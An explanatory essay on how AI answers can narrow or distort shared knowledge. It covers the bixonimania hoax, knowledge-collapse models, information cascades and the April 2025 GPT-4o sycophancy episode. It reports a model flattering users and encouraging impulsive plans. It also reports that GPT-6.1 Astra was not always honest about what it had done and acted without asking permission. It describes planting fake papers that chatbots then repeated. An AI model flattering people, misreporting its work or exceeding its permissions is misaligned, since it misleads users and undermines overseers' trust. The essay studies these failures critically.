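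AI fact-checkers can also do harm by labelling true headlines false. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI fact-checker identified 90 per cent of false headlines but didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, partly because people believed true headlines less when it had wrongly labelled them false. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports better results with newer chatbots, which raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. The researchers had set up these chatbots for the task and required them to consult human fact-checkers such as Snopes, and they warn that general-purpose chatbots may be right less often.

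Removing minority claims makes the remaining ones more reliable only if the system can tell true claims from false ones before people have settled the matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 minority claims will turn out to be true. A system that can recognise most of the true ones might remove 90 per cent of the false claims and only 10 per cent of the true ones, leaving 45 true claims and 95 false ones. A system that can't tell them apart would remove 90 per cent of both, leaving five true claims and 95 false ones, which is the same proportion as before. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) concludes that telling deliberate disinformation from niche, minority or emerging views may ultimately need human judgment.

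The history of stomach ulcers shows why the problem is hard for people too. In 1954, a large American study found no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients. Most specialists came to believe that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and they blamed ulcers on acid and stress. In the early 1980s, two doctors in Perth, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found spiral bacteria in patients with ulcers and argued that infection was the usual cause, but many specialists were unconvinced. In 1984, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer.

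Later trials showed that ulcers rarely came back once antibiotics had killed the bacteria. In 1994, a US government panel recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar cite a general argument by the philosopher Kevin Zollman that fits this history: a community that agrees too early can settle on the worse theory, so it helps if some people keep working on the alternative for a while.

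A chatbot in 1985, however accurate, could not have confirmed that Marshall and Warren were right, because the decisive trials had not taken place. OpenAI currently instructs its models to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support", which in 1985 would have meant attributing ulcers to acid and stress. That answer would have been a reasonable summary of the evidence, and would have done harm only if it left out the infection theory or called it misinformation.

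We remember this case because the minority won. Most challenges to medical opinion fail, and we can't tell from one success how many of the claims that AI answers now leave out deserve to be mentioned. But the 1985 theory already differed from the monastery story in a way that a careful reader could have seen. Existing evidence contradicted the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. The ulcer theory had named researchers, published observations and an obvious test, which was to give patients antibiotics and see whether their ulcers returned. An answer could have given the standard explanation first, then added a sentence saying that bacteria might be the cause and that the test had not yet been done.

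## An invented disease and models of knowledge collapse

In 2024, Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Chatbots described it as a real condition, and so did an article in a medical journal. Other researchers have built mathematical models of how such exchanges between AI systems and their users could narrow what everyone knows.

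### The bixonimania experiment

Osmanović Thunström taught medical and psychology students how language models work, and found that few knew where the training text comes from. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted a claim she could follow from a loose mention on the web to a "full-blown disease" in a chatbot. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared there on 26 April and estimated that bixonimania affected 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) followed on 6 May and described a trial in which blue light turned people's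 eyelids pinker.

Both papers were full of jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The April paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and called its results impressive "as this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* reported recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and finding the strongest effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. Both papers also gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

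Most of these clues were in the body of the papers. The April abstract looks ordinary unless the reader knows that light at 600 nanometres is orange, so a person or program that read only the abstract would have missed nearly every clue. SEE Check, a fact-checking network in southeast Europe, reports that the first paragraph stated that the disease did not exist, but the posted versions don't say so plainly until later.

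In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanović Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen.

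Although she presents the experiment as a lesson about training data, a chatbot that repeated the claim within weeks had probably found it by searching the web, because companies usually take months to train a model on new text and release it. Some of the April answers may have relied on the blog posts alone. The published accounts give examples but omit how many questions the team asked and how many answers rejected the disease. They therefore show that a few planted pages can be enough to get a chatbot to repeat a false claim, but not how often this happens.

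The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) described 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes. Those with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing possible causes, the article called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cited the May preprint.

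Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check that the researchers had probably asked an AI system for rare conditions to include, then checked that the reference looked legitimate without reading it. This is a guess, and an ordinary search could also have led them to the preprint, since its title contains the words "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation". Either way, anyone who read as far as the study design would have come across the made-up participants.

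The journal *Cureus* retracted Banchhor and colleagues' article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to the notice, three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or origin. The invented disease took up only one sentence of the article. The researchers disagreed with the retraction. *Nature* reported on the experiment on 7 April, and the preprint server withdrew the May paper three days later. After the publicity, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania as a hoax. Chatbots also did better on Russian falsehoods that fact-checkers had already addressed.

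### A bad source is a different fault from an invented one

Under a broad definition of hallucination, a chatbot that describes bixonimania as a real disease is hallucinating, because the statement is false. But Gemini reported its source accurately, whereas ChatGPT made up the court cases cited in Mata v. Avianca, so the two faults need different checks.

| Example | Does the source exist? | Does it support the answer? | What would catch the error |
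|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | No | No | Looking up the citation |
| Yo-Yo Ma's missing induction | Yes | No | Reading the linked page |
| Bixonimania | Yes | Yes | Asking whether the source deserves trust |

An automated test of grounding, like the one Oumi ran on AI Overviews, would pass the answer about bixonimania. Penalising wrong guesses, as Kalai and colleagues propose, might not help much either, because two papers and two blog posts give a model some basis for a confident answer. The model would have to detect that all four came from the same few people and that no one else had ever seen a patient with the disease. A list of search results would have included the same pages, but it would at least have shown the reader how few there were.

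A true answer can also leave people knowing less. The Decoder quotes an example from the political scientist Andrew Peterson, in which a user asks what causes inflation and the model replies "monetary policy". Economists would accept that as one cause, but it becomes a problem if millions of people hear only that one.

### Peterson's model of cheap, narrow knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024; published in *AI and Society* in January 2025) models knowledge as a distribution of ideas, with common ones in the centre and rare ones in the tails. Members of a community repeatedly choose between paying full price for a sample from the whole distribution and paying less for an AI-assisted sample that leaves out the tails. What they learn feeds into public belief, and others start from that belief.

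Cutting off the tails of a distribution narrows it more than we might expect. Suppose people's estimates of some quantity follow a bell curve, and an AI repeats only those within one standard deviation of the average. It drops about a third of the estimates, but the standard deviation of the rest is lower by nearly half. If the next generation treats that narrower range as the full one, people have less reason to look beyond it.

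In Peterson's default simulation, a 20 per cent discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. People in the model can pay for the full range of knowledge if they think the rare ideas are worth it, and if enough of them do, the collapse does not happen. But they have to know that there are rare ideas to find. Someone in 1985 who had heard only that acid and stress caused ulcers would have seen little point in paying to read about bacteria.

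The figure of 2.3 comes from a simulation with chosen settings and should not be applied to real chatbots. A free chatbot may save far more than 20 per cent of the time and money that a library search would take, which would make the problem worse. But the harm also depends on how much the AI leaves out, and that may be shrinking, since Wright and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied claims in most model families.

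People can also go back to learning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others based on Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from anthropology. Copying takes less effort than learning from experience, but as more people copy, fewer notice when the world has changed, and out-of-date knowledge spreads until people do no better on average than if nobody copied. In the simulations, the paradox persists when people can also copy from an AI, but disappears when they learn for themselves whenever the AI's answer fails them. That requires them to notice the failure, which the experiments on wrong advice suggest they often don't.

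### Several models instead of one

AI systems can also lose rare ideas when they are trained on one another's output. Computer scientists call this model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model trained this way first loses unusual material and later drifts away from the original text altogether. In an example that Peterson reproduces, a small model continued a passage about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation it was listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

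Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models would resist knowledge collapse better than one. They trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, dividing a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among them. Each copy then wrote continuations of its passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, divided it among the copies as new training text, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that they had not trained on.

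A single model did best at first because it learned from all the text, but it deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly, since each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Four models did best on average over the ten rounds, and the best number of models rose further when the researchers extended one version to twenty rounds. Single-model systems collapsed more severely when the model was larger. Replacing a tenth of the AI text with original Wikipedia text in each round slowed the collapse, though the number of models mattered more.

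The models had at most about 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a tiny fraction of the size of a current chatbot. In the main experiment, AI text replaced human text entirely, whereas on the real web it accumulates alongside human text. The test also measured prediction, not the survival of minority views. Still, the result is a reason to prefer several models trained on different material. Having many brands would not help much if they all trained on the same web pages.

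### When a more accurate AI means less knowledge

Peterson's model and model collapse both begin with an AI that leaves something out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how knowledge could shrink even if the AI's advice is excellent. The paper separates general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from knowledge of one's own case, such as how much risk one can afford. A person who studies investment gains both and adds a little to what the community knows. If an AI recommends a portfolio, that person has much less reason to study, and the community loses what they would have added.

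No one has a selfish reason to prevent this. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from fixing their own program, and writing up the solution on a public forum mostly helps strangers.

General knowledge also goes out of date, so each generation has to add to it. In simplified notation, the model's equation is

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *S*

Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge (how close the community's best estimate tends to be), *C* is what the current generation adds, *S* is how much the world changes, and *X*′ is what the next generation inherits. Suppose *X* is 10, *C* is 2.5 and *S* is 0.02. Learning raises precision to 12.5 and change brings it back to 10, so it stays level from one generation to the next. If *C* falls by a quarter and remains there, precision settles at about 8.8, a loss of 12 per cent, which is well short of a collapse.

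Collapse requires a feedback loop in which shrinking general knowledge makes it less useful to study one's own case, so people study less and general knowledge shrinks further. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people reduce their learning effort when its payoff falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse becomes a trap if this elasticity is above 4.

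The number comes from comparing how quickly the learning needed and the learning people do fall as general knowledge declines. Once general knowledge is scarce, halving it cuts the learning needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people only halve their learning in response, so they eventually do more than enough and knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they cut their learning to an eighth and fall further behind with each halving.

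Above 4, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep most of it as long as the AI is not too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, the community ends up with none, however much it had at the start. Below 4, there is no trap, but a more accurate AI still reduces how much the community knows. In both cases, people are best off with a moderately accurate AI.

Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the model, proposes a drastic remedy, a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. Such a limit would mean deliberately giving some patients and investors worse advice, which many would follow. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, are the model's other remedy and avoid this harm. In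 the model, they always raise welfare and make collapse less likely.

Critics have attacked the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on, and that the basic model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's part in designing new proteins, so that assumption is already false in some fields. In an extension where AI does add knowledge, they find that human learning still declines but the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Real communities have older members who teach, and some people who would study a subject even if it paid nothing.

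The most extreme result also depends on the assumption that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. That is true for a doctor, who must understand disease to treat symptoms, but a patient can benefit from the right pill without that understanding. If such advice had even a little value by itself, people in the model would always have some reason to learn, and general knowledge could not vanish completely.

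*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also notes that similar alarms have a long history. Peterson gives an example from the twelfth century, when the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te blamed the spread of books for a decline in scholarship and the repetition of errors. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about new alarms, although books, unlike AI systems, did not answer questions about a reader's own case.

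### Information cascades

People lost useful evidence by following one another long before chatbots existed. Suppose doctors choose in turn between two treatments, one of which is better. Each doctor has private evidence that points to the better treatment 70 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not why.

The first doctor follows their own evidence, and we assume the second does too, even when it conflicts with the first doctor's choice. If both choose the same treatment, it makes sense for the third to choose it as well, because two earlier choices outweigh one piece of contrary evidence. Every later doctor is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that evidence never becomes public.

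The first two doctors are both right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong treatment is therefore

0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16 per cent.

A doctor who joins a cascade is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent alone, so joining is sensible. But a thousand doctors who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong, while a thousand in a cascade may be relying on the evidence of only two of them. Peterson notes that cascades become more likely when people have to give something up to get their own evidence, as they give up time whenever they check a chatbot's answer.

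A shared AI answer can start a cascade when people publish what they were told. It isn't a cascade by itself, because chatbot users mostly don't see one another's choices. The citation in *Cureus* looked like a second source for bixonimania but added no evidence, and Osmanović Thunström believes it made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. If other papers had cited the *Cureus* paper, a reader would have seen several apparently independent sources that all led back to her jokes. Cascades are fragile, because a little public evidence can outweigh the two or three observations they rest on. Bixonimania lasted about two years and then lost its credibility in a few weeks.

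### A vote of 25 people against one AI

The same conflict between what is best for each person and what is best for the group appears even when people don't answer one after another. Suppose an AI is right on 91 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a figure borrowed from the score of Google's overviews in Oumi's test, and 25 people are each right 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who defers to the AI makes fewer than a third as many mistakes. But if the 25 people make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 98 per cent of the time, because at least 13 of them would have to be wrong at once for it to fail.

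The vote becomes less accurate as people begin to defer to the AI. These figures assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to those of the people who still judge for themselves.

| People who defer to the AI | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 98.3% |
| 5 of 25 | 97.8% |
| 10 of 25 | 92.1% |
| 13 or more | 91.0% |

The first few people to defer do little harm. By the time ten have deferred, almost all of the advantage is gone, because their ten votes all match the AI's answer and are always right or wrong together. Although everyone who switched has become more accurate, the group's error rate has more than quadrupled.

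The group would do better still by using the AI without deferring to it. If all 25 people first judged for themselves and then counted the AI's answer as just under three votes, the group would be right about 99 per cent of the time. People need to judge first because someone who has seen the AI's answer can no longer give an independent one.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because people read the same newspapers, went to similar schools and fall for the same tempting errors, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Suppose that each person is right 80 per cent of the time on three out of four questions, but a common misconception reduces this to 40 per cent on the fourth. The average is still 70 per cent, but the majority is now right on only about 79 per cent of questions, so the group should prefer the AI. Before Marshall and Warren's theory gained acceptance, a majority of 25 ulcer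 specialists would have blamed acid and stress. The case for keeping people's separate judgments is strongest where they have different evidence, such as when engineers have each met a different bug.

Most questions never go to a vote, either. People pool what they know by writing it down, and a language model trained on that writing is a rough way of counting votes. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn across different conditions. One plausible reason is that it starts learning from opinions it has just shaped. Separate systems trained on particular topics or communities improve learning, and replacing them with one global system worsens learning in at least one respect.

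### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia since 2022

The model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar predicts that people will learn less, and so contribute less to shared knowledge, when AI can advise them on their own problems. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, is the best-studied case. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing there. The estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona and others, who compared the site's activity in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

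The comparison matters because the decline has other explanations. Stack Overflow had been losing activity for years before ChatGPT. Newcomers complained of strict moderators who closed their questions as duplicates, and many common questions already had good answers. These causes could account for a gradual decline, but they don't easily explain a sudden drop relative to the other sites just after ChatGPT appeared. The 25 per cent figure covers only the first months after the release, and activity has fallen much further since. The comparison is less useful for the later decline, because chatbots have become good at mathematics and people in more countries can use them.

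A fall in questions does not necessarily mean a loss of knowledge, since people may have stopped asking only about things the site already explained. If so, the remaining questions should have become better on average. But del Rio-Chanona and others found that users rated new posts about as highly as before, which suggests that worthwhile questions disappeared along with the trivial ones. However, votes are a crude measure of how much a post adds, and some discussion may have moved to other public sites.

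Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Lyu and others, who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not produce that pattern by itself. But ChatGPT may be a good substitute mainly on popular, well-covered subjects, where the articles already needed less work. Losing readers could matter more in the long run, because people who get Wikipedia's content through a chatbot or an AI Overview don't see the edit button beside a mistake.

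Acemoglu and colleagues write that this evidence "strongly indicates" that people left Stack Overflow for AI tools, while the Stone Center calls the evidence from both sites "suggestive". The stronger wording seems fair for the claim that ChatGPT drew people away, but it would be too strong for knowledge collapse, which concerns what the community knows rather than how often people post. Under the model's equation, a lasting drop of a quarter in contributions would reduce the stock of knowledge by at most about 13 per cent, unless it also led people to learn less and less.

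Researchers could test for that further decline in software, where general knowledge goes out of date quickly. They could compare how well chatbots and programmers fix faults in tools released before 2022, which Stack Overflow covers in detail, and in tools released since. If both do worse on the newer tools, and the gap widens as fewer people post on the forum, the feedback in the model is probably real. If official manuals and AI systems that can run and test code eliminate that gap, programmers still have access to the kind of knowledge the forum provided.

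## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against user approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Before the release, some of the company's testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of the users who had tried the update.

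Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic chatbot may mislead people without inventing any facts. If it calls a weak business plan promising, the user gets the answer they hoped for and has little reason to check it.

### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail.

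In the last stage of training, the model answers prompts, and several reward signals score its answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

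Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

or *w* > 1/3. Now suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. With both, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no reversal.

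### The evidence before the release

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. The results were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

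OpenAI next ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the results in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

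Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

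Both versions could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test result. But the difference affects how we judge the decision, because vague unease is hard to act on. A complaint about flattery can be tested, for instance by giving the old and new versions a hundred bad business plans and counting how many each one praises. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have postponed the launch briefly and checked.

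OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. Good results on both were no reason to think the testers were mistaken, since the evaluations did not measure sycophancy and users may like a model more because it flatters them.

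### How the update came to be withdrawn

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

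Someone who asks about opening a soggy cereal café as a joke already knows the answer, so the flattery is obvious. A person who sincerely wanted to open one might have received the same praise and been pleased. The complaints probably came mostly from people who had noticed the flattery, so how quickly they arrived is little evidence of how soon anyone who believed it would have spoken up.

Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the April update within days, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with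 GPT-5, which was less validating.

An earlier sign had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

### How an average hides rare harm

Suppose an update pleases users in two more conversations out of every 100, but does serious harm in one out of every 5,000. The pleasing conversations raise approval by 2 percentage points. The harmful ones make up 0.02 per cent of the total, so even if every harmed user switches from approval to disapproval, they lower approval by only 0.02 points, and the company sees a net rise of 1.98 points.

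An A/B test of ordinary size would not detect that loss. If about 70 per cent of conversations win approval and the company compares 20,000 conversations with each version, chance typically moves the difference by about half a point. A rise of 2 points would be clear, but detecting a fall of 0.02 points reliably would take roughly 80 million conversations with each version. Looking for the harm directly is far easier. Someone who reads 15,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful case, provided they can recognise it.

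The average also counts a pleasing answer and a serious harm as equal and opposite votes. In this example, 100 more people are pleased for each person seriously harmed. The update is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 100 times as bad as a pleasing answer is good, which is hard to believe if the harm is a manic episode or an abandoned treatment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week, then at the example's rates the update would please 10 million more people a week and seriously harm 100,000.

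Even the 0.02 points may not appear in the data, because people who are flattered or misled don't usually report a fault. If a chatbot encourages a user to quit a job, the user may press thumbs-up that evening, which counts as approval, and regret the decision months later. In the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI advice were also much more confident in answers that were usually wrong. Rating buttons work better for faults that users can see immediately, such as a garbled reply. To detect harmful advice, a company would have to read samples of conversations or ask people again weeks later.

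In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5's release, it analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, since any product with 800 million weekly users will have many users who are ill. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An approval score would miss events like these, although the cases can't establish a rate and the April update was live too briefly to explain most of them.

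### How much weight a tester's doubt deserves

We know about these testers' doubts because they were right. Testers probably also doubt many updates that turn out to be harmless, but nobody publishes an explanation of those. OpenAI has not published figures on how often its testers object or how often they are right, so this episode alone can't show how much weight to give the next objection.

Suppose five updates in 100 have a serious fault and testers raise doubts about four of those five. How reliably a doubt indicates a fault then depends on how often testers also object to harmless updates.

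| Harmless updates that testers doubt | Doubted updates per 100 | Doubted updates with a serious fault | Delay pays if a bad launch costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 46% | 1.2 times a needless delay |
| 20% | 23 | 17% | 4.75 times a needless delay |
| 60% | 61 | 7% | 14 times a needless delay |

In the middle row, five out of six doubts are false alarms, but a delay is still sensible if a bad launch does more than about five times the damage of a needless delay. This assumes that the extra time is enough to find and fix the fault. In the last row, testers object so often that their doubts raise the estimated risk of a bad launch only from 5 to 7 per cent.

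To find out which row applies, a company would need testers to write down what seems wrong, and how confident they are, before they see the user results. It would also have to record what happened to every update, including those that nobody doubted. OpenAI said it had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year. At that pace, if one update in 20 had a serious fault, it would take about 20 years to collect even five examples. The record would therefore have to include smaller problems and the many candidate versions that never reach the public. A company could also give testers deliberately faulty versions, without telling them, and see whether they notice the faults.

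If the company abandons an update because of testers' doubts, the record also won't show whether those doubts were justified. Someone would have to examine the abandoned version to find out.

A rule that any doubt stops a release would also have drawbacks. Users would wait longer for improvements and for fixes to the old version, which in this case was sycophantic too. Testers might keep mild doubts to themselves if each one could cancel months of colleagues' work. A better rule might be to run a short, targeted test whenever a tester has a doubt, and to stop the release only if the test confirms the doubt or the doubt involves severe harm.

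### What OpenAI promised and did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

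The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch is OpenAI's cancellation in September 2026 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The cancellation was a change from 2025, when OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress.

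According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, so the decision to cancel its launch did not depend on anyone's impressions. OpenAI is not known to have stopped a launch because of testers' doubts when the measurements looked good, which is what it failed to do in April 2025. It may have done so privately, since a company can fix a candidate model before the public hears of it.

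Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that such changes involve a trade-off, because a model also has to avoid "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly improved on laziness, so cancelling it deprived users of that improvement.

Some outside critics want companies to rely less on judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace the qualitative thresholds in its safety rules with quantitative ones. A number is harder to reinterpret when a launch date is near. However, a company can only set a number for a risk it has thought to measure, so testers are most useful for finding faults that no test covers yet. In April 2025, OpenAI had no quantitative threshold for sycophancy.

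OpenAI still had commercial reasons to follow user approval. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Warnings that the public could see

OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers supports the third claim, that warnings of failure lose out, because the testers were right and OpenAI trusted the model's popularity more. Its withdrawal of the update a few days later is evidence against the claim. The withdrawal was helped by the fact that anyone could reproduce the flattery and post a screenshot, whereas people who for years reported errors in the British Post Office's Horizon computer system could each see only their own accounts.

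Departing staff's warnings about AI companies can also attract enormous attention. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew when heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

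Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's earlier warning, posted on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, posted on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument. By September, many Americans had turned against new data centres, and senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Attention can also spread in a cascade, whether or not the warning is true.

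The response to Coxon shows that people sometimes listen to critics of popular products. It is weaker evidence that they listen to the right warnings, because Coxon's warning was about a future catastrophe and nobody can check it yet, whereas OpenAI's users could check whether ChatGPT was flattering them.

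## The Post Office Horizon system and isolated reports of computer error

Horizon is ordinary accounting software, not AI. It is a useful case because court judgments and a public inquiry have documented in detail how the British Post Office discounted reports of Horizon errors for about twenty years.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. Some soon found that Horizon recorded more cash than their branch held, and they could not explain the shortfall. Many paid the difference themselves. To keep trading, others signed accounts stating that the cash was there, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

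Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office prosecuted 736 people itself (*Global Relay's Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*). English law allows it to do this without the police or state prosecutors. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the first press investigation in 2009.

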